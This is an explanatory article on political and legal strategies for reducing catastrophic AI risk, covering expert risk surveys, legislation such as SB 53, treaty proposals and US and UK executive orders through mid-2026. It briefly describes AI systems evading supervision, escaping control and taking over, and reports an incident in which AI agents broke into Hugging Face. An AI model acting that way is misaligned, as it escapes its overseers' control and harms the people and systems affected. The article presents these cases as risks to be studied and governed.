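# Political strategies and democratic advocacy for reducing catastrophic AI risk

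## What catastrophic AI risk is and how politics can act on it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass casualties, very large damage or a permanent loss of human control. Since 2023 a growing number of people have tried to reduce it by political means. They lobby legislators, fund candidates, march, draft bills, and press presidents and prime ministers to act on their own authority. Some want a ban on the most capable systems, some want regulation of the companies that build them, and others want light rules because they expect heavy ones to do more harm than good. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Laws identify these companies by computing power, revenue or spending, and the thresholds differ from law to law.

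### Three routes to catastrophe

The easiest route to explain is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses an AI system to build a weapon or attack computer networks. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes one version from researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, in which someone creates new pathogens in a laboratory, delivers them to several places and lets them spread. Humans still run that attack, and AI helps design it. How much help would be enough is disputed. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, argues that such a project would more likely fail, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of steps all have to be right.

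Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it, evades the people supervising it, and becomes too capable for them to stop, even if no one intended harm. The main concerns are superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, has warned that people could lose control of such a process. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

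The remaining route is concentration of power, in which a company, a government or a faction inside either uses AI to gain a position that nobody else can contest. Rulers and owners have always needed other people's labour, thought and consent, which people can withhold by striking, refusing to buy or voting against them. If AI can do the work, withholding it matters less. Legislation addresses this route less than the other two. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 mentions weapon creation, cyberattacks and loss of control over models in its summary of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, but not concentration of power.

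Measures against one catastrophic risk can also make another worse. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Spreading them keeps power from concentrating in a few companies but makes malicious users harder to restrain. Someone who fears bioweapons and someone who fears a corporate or state monopoly on AI may both call themselves AI safety advocates but want opposite laws.

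### How far experts disagree

Estimates of likelihood depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. An outcome was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilization-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level between 2025 and 2030. The average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for centralization of power, and 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities",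 a category that covers mass harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misaligned aims or accident.

Saeri and colleagues then asked the panel to imagine that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The figures fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for power and 12% for dangerous capabilities. This drop is probably the most interesting result for politics, since it suggests that ordinary policy could remove about two fifths of the danger, though much would remain. The estimate is rough. The researchers did not specify the efforts, so each expert pictured a different package, and nobody asked which measures would work.

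The survey has other limitations. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that it had no influence on the data or the analysis. Harm can also meet the financial threshold and still fall far short of extinction. The researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the harms already cost more than $10 billion a year.

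Experts give much lower odds to more severe events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on whether AI would lead to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. By 2100 the figures were 10% and 2%. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A politician can therefore quote very different numbers from "the experts", and to be honest needs to name the event along with the percentage.

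The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the talk of extinction is unfounded. Marcus accepts that AI does harm now and carries real risks, but has never seen a careful account of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing every one of them. Marcus also argues that a decade of such warnings has drawn investors to the frontier developers and made those companies richer and more powerful. If that is right, warnings about loss of control have helped concentrate power. The objection about extinction does not apply to the Delphi figures, most of which concern events that would leave nearly everyone alive.

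### The chain from concern to lower risk

A political campaign affects AI models only through a series of people. Voters become concerned, and the issue gains salience, which means that it starts to decide votes or that candidates believe it will. Legislators take positions and pass a law, officials enforce it, and developers change their conduct. Finally, the new conduct has to make catastrophe less likely. If each of the six links between these seven stages had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). The figures are invented, and real links are not independent, since one scandal can strengthen several at once. Still, the arithmetic helps explain how a movement can win over the public and change very little.

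Some strategies skip early steps in the chain. A lobbyist goes straight to legislators, and a president can issue an order without waiting for a statute. In both cases, the resulting law or order must still be enforced, change conduct and reduce risk.

Public concern about AI often lacks salience, in that people who tell pollsters they are worried still vote on other issues. Shocks can change this quickly. Jasmine Sun, a writer who spoke on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* in September 2026, said the public was already angry about data centres when it learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In her account, the two kinds of alarm merged. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period, often after a shock, when a change that was politically impossible can pass. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha,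 2026) notes that many researchers expect costly measures to become feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. The drawback of a strategy that relies on this is that the incident has to happen first, and it may be a large one.

Greater salience may not change legislators' positions, because most safety laws spread their benefits thinly over everyone, while the burden falls on the few who must slow down or spend money. Those few have a strong reason to organise. Economists know this problem well, and Mengesha describes it for preparedness. In the United States, much of the money on all sides moves through super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may do some election work and need not name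 its donors publicly.

Sympathetic legislators may still pass nothing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan blame veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. They observed in May 2026 that there was still no concrete federal action even on measures supported both by experts who are alarmed about AI risk and by those who are not, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. Legislators may also pass a weaker bill than the one they began with. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030, and its revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, to address opposition. Even after a state law passes, a federal law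 on the same subject can override it, which is called preemption.

Enforcing a law depends on what officials can find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that compliance would rest on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Officials also need the power to act on what they learn. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, uses the phrase "visibility without authority" for arrangements such as AI reporting duties that come with no power to order a pause. It links this pattern to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

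Even if the largest developers do behave more carefully, the danger may come from somebody else. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If so, a rule that binds only the leading developers would delay misuse by a few months at most. It may help more against loss of control, if the most capable systems are also the hardest to supervise.

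### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The table orders the main legal instruments by how far each limits what a developer may do.

| Instrument | What the law requires or allows | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes safety plans, test results or risk assessments | Release any model, provided it publishes |
| Incident reporting | The developer tells an authority when something has gone wrong | Release any model; the report follows the event |
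| Audits | Outsiders check the developer's claims against its records and systems | Release after a bad audit, unless the law attaches a penalty |
| Liability | Victims or the state sue for the harm a model causes | Release, and bear the cost if harm follows |
| Licensing or blocking | An authority must approve a model, or may stop one | Proceed once the authority is satisfied |
| Pause | Developers stop a kind of work for a set time or until they meet a condition | Resume afterwards |
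| Ban | Developers may not build or release a class of system | Work only outside that class |

Actual laws combine these approaches. California's SB 53 requires both disclosure and incident reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, according to the official digest on CalMatters, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Laws that impose such duties often protect whistleblowers too because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, much AI development happens out of public view. Without an insider or an auditor, officials have to rely on what the company chooses to report.

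Liability is the hardest to classify because, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, it both responds to harm, by compensating victims, and prevents it, by deterring companies. But it deters only a company that expects to survive and pay. Liability therefore deters least when a catastrophe would be large enough to bankrupt the developer, and most of the harms that concern advocates here are that large.

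This is the main argument for the lower rows of the table. Prevention is worth more when nobody can undo the harm, as Curl and Rozenshtein argue, but legislators then have to guess the harm in advance and may forbid much that is harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan object that licensing restricts companies for what other people might do with their tools, based on harms that have not yet occurred, and they expect the restrictions to grow with each new model. Their earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, went further and argued that drastic interventions would make things much worse. They would rather spend on resilience, such as better software patching for hospitals and power grids or screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The table omits these measures because they require nothing of AI developers. But they do require money and coordination from the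 same legislatures that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as barely able to act, so resilience depends on politics about as much as licensing does.

"Ban" covers more than one demand. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) codes absolute bans, conditional bans and moratoriums separately. A ban that ends once scientists can show that a system is safe is closer to very strict licensing than to a permanent ban, and campaigners on both sides have reasons to obscure the difference.

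### Three things people call transparency

Nearly everyone in these debates favours transparency, partly because the word has three meanings. Developer disclosure, the instrument in the first row of the table, means rules that make AI companies publish safety plans, test results or incident reports. Process openness is how far the public can see who drafts, funds and bargains over a policy. Candour is whether advocates tell lawmakers and voters what they believe about the risk. Softened language is common enough that insiders remark on it. Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that Marcus reproduces that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but phrase things for the press so as to sound sensible.

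An invented campaign, the Lakeside Alliance, shows how the three can diverge. Two donors fund it through a 501(c)(4), and the public never learns their names. Its director believes that superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone and that only an international ban would help much. The director mentions neither belief to state legislators, for fear of sounding unhinged, and talks about consumer confidence instead. Over a month of private calls, the Alliance's lawyers and the lobbyists of two developers agree that the bill will require companies to publish safety plans and that the Alliance will drop its demand for audits. The bill passes easily, and every large developer in the state now posts a safety plan on its website.

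The Alliance won developer disclosure by giving up an open process and candour. Its director could fairly reply that the plans are now public and that a franker campaign might have won nothing. But the legislators believe the problem was modest and that a modest law has dealt with it. When the director returns two years later to ask for a ban, they will want to know why nobody mentioned extinction the first time, and opponents will call the first bill a pretext. The campaign also built no informed public concern, so the next law will again depend on the two donors and on what the lobbyists will accept.

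## Whether political will is what is missing

Some campaigners think researchers already know how to make AI much safer, but people in power lack the political will to impose burdens on AI developers. Critics reply that a law cannot solve an open technical problem, or that the danger does not justify the burdens.

Developers leave known precautions unused. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 59%. Anthropic could therefore gain 24 points by copying others, while the remaining 41 depend on things that no company yet does. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, once thought the problem needed a brilliant insight. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would remove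 much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to adopt.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks only law would work

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that one built now would kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted and campaigns for a treaty to prevent this.

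The essay argues that smaller acts of restraint, whether by individuals, companies or single countries, would not be enough. If a researcher quits, somebody else makes the same discovery a few months later. A chief executive who tried to close an AI laboratory would lose the job, and if the owners closed it, the staff would move to competitors. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its share of the chips, since Nvidia, the main supplier, cannot meet demand. A country that banned data centres would leave its citizens in as much danger as before, because a superintelligence in Iceland could kill people anywhere.

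Yudkowsky contrasts partial limits on AI research with climate campaigning, where stopping one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would save nobody and only delay everyone's death slightly. This conclusion is too hasty because it assumes that nobody would use the delay well. An extra year might let researchers make systems safer or let diplomats finish a treaty.

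The same reasoning rules out violence, which has been under discussion since somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky argues that AI development would continue without Altman and that the attack harms the movement against AI development. He also cites evidence that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Some commenters disputed this, arguing that successful violent groups conceal their violence afterwards and that few academics want to publish a paper saying violence works. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests do not work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Yudkowsky's main argument, that the industry easily replaces people and firms, does not depend on these statistics.

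The remaining option is a rule that states enforce everywhere. Yudkowsky would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an illegal data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky openly calls this force, but defends it as force that people can predict and avoid, like the force behind tax law. The precedent is nuclear non-proliferation. A treaty regime slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought was the only way to stop every country from building a bomb.

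### Popular laws that legislatures do not pass

If the argument is right, it shows what kind of law would be needed and leaves open how anyone would get it. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, but thinks that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's case should take up electoral politics. Many readers of such essays expect politicians to act of their own accord once AI becomes frightening enough. Kuperman answers with three American examples:

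- Majorities have supported legal cannabis since 2013, and federal law still forbids it.
- More people have wanted to end the embargo on Cuba than to keep it since 1999. The embargo began in 1960 and, apart from a lull under President Obama, continues.
- Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency full authority to regulate it only in 2016, and the agency banned chrysotile, a common form, in 2024.

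Kuperman concludes that Congress does not reliably pass even popular measures when ignoring them threatens nobody's re-election. AI regulation also faces a rich lobby.

The examples are good evidence that public approval is not enough. They are weaker evidence for Kuperman's remedy, since none shows electoral pressure overcoming this sort of resistance, and the asbestos ban eventually came from an agency. Kuperman also has a candidate to promote, as the essay ends with an appeal for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to become president. One commenter, using invented odds, preferred a 10% chance of persuading an ordinary president to accept a treaty over a 1% chance of electing a sympathetic outsider. Kuperman replied that people can pursue both, and that politicians will not listen until they see that voters care.

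### Researchers and advocates

Lobbyists for AI safety laws sometimes write the value of their field's policy work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, better ideas change almost nothing. They accept that technical safety methods may spread without advocacy, since developers want AI that follows instructions, but policy ideas have opponents, and the people who must hear them are busy. A congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, would have one hour a year for each proposal.

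The director of a Washington lobbying group estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one. If, very crudely, Q grows in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, dividing the same 258 or so posts equally between research and advocacy would raise the product of P and Q by about 48%. The true gain could be larger, because published research remains useful after its writers change jobs, or much smaller, because many good researchers would make poor lobbyists. The director was raising money for advocacy, and most people who argue for this shift would benefit from it.

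A more serious difficulty is that Q can be negative. When a law is bad, more effective advocacy for it does more harm. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that early action would lock in the wrong rules, and he does not trust the US government with much power over AI. Advocates answer that some measures are very likely to help, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before it releases a billion-dollar model. That is plausible for mild measures, but it is harder to be as confident about the measures that Yudkowsky thinks necessary.

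Advocates also say that most officials have never had a serious conversation about loss of control. An exact-phrase search of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance found only one that mentioned AI takeover, but such a search misses submissions that used other words. A broader count found worries about loss of control in about 7%, though only around ten submissions discussed extinction or permanent human disempowerment. These low numbers do not prove that officials are unaware of the risk. After an AI summit in Delhi, Ball reported that global policy circles regard talk of human-level AI as impolite and faintly discrediting because they see it as an American imperialist idea. Advocates will need something other than more briefings to persuade officials who have already heard the warning and dismissed it.

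Persuasion is slow. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best-tested methods, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Advocates infer that policymakers need many meetings with many messengers, which is why groups such as ControlAI brief legislators one by one. A funder, however, could equally infer that changing each mind will be expensive.

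### What more political will would buy

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, has tried to put numbers on the benefit. They refer to a ladder of plans that Greenblatt and five co-authors developed in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 about how the world might handle superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who previously worked at OpenAI, explained the plans in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

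- Plan D: companies race to automate their own research, with government help to beat China.
- Plan C: the United States adds modest safeguards, but only as many as its lead of a few months allows.
- Plan B: the same, with sabotage or other pressure to hold China back.
- Plan A: the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and delay superintelligence until about 2040.
- Plan S: governments shut the work down.

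Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D, which is roughly the present course, and 7% under Plan A. If a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the risk would fall by 0.01 × (45 − 7) = 0.38 percentage points. Greenblatt later raised the figure for Plan A to about 19%, which cuts the reduction to 0.26 points. If a takeover killed everyone, a reduction of that size would still save more than 20 million lives in expectation, which is why people who accept the estimates think a campaign is worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed.

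This calculation rests almost entirely on Greenblatt's judgement. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. But the contest could not test estimates of takeover risk under a treaty that does not exist. One revision to the estimates cut the calculated benefit by nearly a third. If the risk under Plan D were put at 2%, the same campaign could reduce it by at most 0.02 points. Subtracting one risk estimate from the other also attributes the whole difference to the plan. A world that signed such a treaty would probably have seen clearer evidence of danger, and its companies might have become more careful even without the treaty.

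How much a campaign can raise the chance of a deal is just as uncertain. According to the written summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. One extra percentage point would therefore be an increase of between a twentieth and a fifth in the chance of a deal. Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pursuing, partly because a weaker version would still help. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians.

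### When only one country slows down

Opponents of regulation can also use Yudkowsky's point about Iceland. If a national ban cannot protect a country's own citizens, they can ask why the United States should handicap itself while China continues. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this view before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

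| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Only the order of the payoffs matters, but the numbers help show what a change of belief could do. Suppose racing also lowers a country's payoff by *c*, because its own AI might escape control or its rival might attack to stop it. If the other country holds back, racing now yields 4 − *c*, so holding back is better once *c* exceeds 1. If the other country races, racing remains better until *c* exceeds 2. Between those values, each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do so, which makes verification very valuable.

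Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises several risks, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever wins and preventive war. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They think racing could make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but that rivals respond to what a country does. Kokotajlo adds that AI may well turn on its owners, which nuclear weapons were never very likely to do, so whoever is ahead has a selfish reason to stop. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate itself first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow them too.

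Getting both governments to sign would still be hard. Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario, suggests in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. Some critics Mowshowitz quotes expect the United States to insist on keeping its lead and China to refuse any deal that preserves it. If they are right, there may be no terms both would accept. A signed deal might also not last. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and gives this as a reason to use a pause quickly instead of planning for fifty years.

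Inspectors would also have to find the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, calls such estimates plausible but uncertain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case control over large data centres would come too late.

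### Secrecy and democratic control

Racing also encourages secrecy. Kokotajlo says that AI companies hide their work for competitive reasons and to protect their image, and he fears that one to three of them could choose the values of very powerful AI in secret. The democratic argument against racing is that voters and legislators cannot deliberate about systems if they do not know that the systems exist or what they are for, and they may find out only when it is too late to object. Plan A would therefore require developers to publish their training methods and research activity while keeping customers' conversations private.

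Some democratic deliberation is possible even under secrecy. Legislatures have overseen secret weapons programmes for decades through committees whose members see classified material. But that arrangement gives the public little say, and it depends on legislators knowing which questions to ask.

Disclosure can also make AI less safe. The commenter who worried about efficient methods wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, noting that Google had openly published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to them if there were the political will and a way to reduce that harm. So even people who want to slow AI down disagree about whether the law should require research to be disclosed or restrict its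 spread.

### Problems that a law would leave unsolved

A treaty can give researchers time, but they still have to solve alignment, which means making AI pursue what its makers intend. Kokotajlo thinks they probably could with enough years and help from trustworthy AI, but he expects they will not manage it in time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written even if both governments kept to it, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He sees Plan A's main promise as the chance that it might produce evidence frightening enough to move leaders to Plan S.

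Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argues against delay by asking what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos safe. Mythos is the Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws alarmed governments in 2026. Tabarrok thinks that alignment has improved along with capability and that customers will keep paying for AI they can control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fairly present the good argument behind this view, which is that researchers learn most from studying powerful systems and may need such systems as assistants. That argument counts heavily against stopping now. Plan A partly avoids this objection by letting AI reach the level of top human experts before the long pause, but this means accepting more danger before the pause begins.

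Polarisation could undo the political effort. Some advocates believe that their colleagues made AI safety look like a Democratic cause by working so closely with the Biden administration. Others think Republican opposition is not deeply held and is mostly a rejection of Biden. Either way, economic policy could split the parties later. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes how the scenario's limits on robot numbers could do this, with Democrats demanding strict caps to protect jobs and Republicans demanding loose ones to create wealth. Advocates can insist on sponsors from both parties, but they would move more slowly.

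### If AI is a normal technology

All of these plans lose most of their appeal if superintelligence is far away or impossible. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for resilience over restriction, are the best-known defenders of treating AI as a normal technology. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, including Lee, who do not, with each side baffled by the other's intuition.

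The writer Ramez Naam expects steeply diminishing returns to keep AI from improving at a runaway pace, and thinks Plan A's controls would violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Naam accepts that the plan's designers want to avoid authoritarianism but still calls their proposals authoritarian. Naam does support some measures, such as outside audits. If Naam's premises are right, more political will for Plan A's controls would be dangerous, because it would give governments sweeping powers over computing when there was no catastrophe to prevent. Mowshowitz strongly rejects those premises but agrees that anyone who holds them should oppose the plan.

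Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does not know which side is right. He favours defences that would be useful either way, including secure hardware, protection against pandemics and software that can be proved correct. But he admits that these do not settle whether to slow AI down. For that, he suggests that the two sides agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and consider a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them occur. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the triggers never to occur, and people worried about AI could accept it because they expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how often developers and governments have passed earlier warning signs without stopping. A statute could make the triggers binding, if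 a legislature would pass one before any of them had occurred.

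## What presidents and prime ministers did on their own authority

A head of government can act on AI without waiting for a legislature. British and American leaders have done so repeatedly since 2023, and one of their measures took a leading model off the market three days after its release. Such measures are quick, but they depend on who holds office and who that person listens to.

### Sunak's summit and the testing institutes

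On 1 and 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gathered governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but took on no legal duties. Sunak had argued the week before that governments should not rush to write laws for AI they did not yet understand, and should first learn to test it.

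Britain therefore set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own during the summit. Neither country needed a new law to do this. The institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But developers decide what to share with them and when, and can release a model regardless of the findings.

Both institutes survived after the leaders who founded them left office, though later governments renamed them and narrowed their focus towards security. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The British institute was still testing leading models in 2026. Both institutes probably survived because even officials concerned only with hacking want to know what new models can do.

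Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and it won a majority of more than 170 seats. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative programme, repeated the aim without announcing a bill, and ministers had still not published one by the end of 2025. The government could have passed almost any bill with that majority, but it had other priorities, including attracting AI investment.

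### Biden's reporting order

President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. An executive order directs how federal agencies use powers that Congress has already granted. For the reporting rules, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity.

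This gave officials information but no new power to stop a training run or a release. The reports also stayed inside the government, so the order led developers to disclose little to the public. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) calls the approach light-touch and notes that many experts had wanted more.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to require regular reporting but had not finalized it. Trump would have needed both houses of Congress to remove the same duties from a statute.

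### Public comments on the AI Action Plan

Three days later Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House asked the public for ideas and by mid-March had received more than 10,000 comments, which it later published. This process was quite open by the standards of AI policy. But while an agency making a regulation must normally respond to significant objections, officials writing a presidential plan have no such duty. When the plan was published in July 2025, the public could not learn why the White House had accepted some suggestions and ignored others.

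OpenAI and Google asked the government to support their right to train models on copyrighted work, while more than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers wrote to oppose it. Trump's AI plan did not mention copyright, but in a speech on the day of its release he said that nobody could expect AI companies to pay for every article or book they used. OpenAI had also asked the federal government to override state AI laws. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and Trump went further against those laws with an executive order in December 2025.

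The plan did give people worried about catastrophic risk some of what they wanted. It called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, more research on controlling AI systems, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Anthropic, among others, had asked for federal testing. It is impossible to establish whether the comments led to these measures, because officials had their own reasons to want them and many of the organisations that commented could also speak to officials privately.

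### The order that Trump signed at the second attempt

By spring 2026 the White House wanted to see the strongest AI models before their public release, because Anthropic's Mythos was good at finding security flaws. Officials drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity and invited the heads of five companies to a signing on 21 May.

The White House called off the ceremony for Trump's AI executive order about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar" (the White House official in charge of AI policy), had telephoned the president that morning without the staff's knowledge. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Axios' *Trump's AI executive order face-plant*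 adds that some technology executives also opposed the order.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, this time in private, as Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* notes. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
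2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

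The order adds that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm. A 30-day period leaves less time for testing than a 90-day one, but it also makes the queue manageable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at once with 90 days and about two with 30.

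Biden's order required developers to report the results of their own tests. Trump's lets officials test the model itself, which should tell them more, but only if the developer agrees. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so the process could miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens or evading supervision. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check where it lies. Under earlier voluntary agreements, which the Commerce Department announced in May, Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit models for testing, but the details later disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

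While the order was still in doubt, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without settled rules the government would seek access through back channels and overreact when something frightening happened. Rozenshtein may have a conflict of interest, because his biography for *Scaling Laws*, a podcast he makes with Frazier and Kraus, lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from his university. His biography with the May article does not mention Anthropic, so he may have joined after it was published.

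### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company said the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

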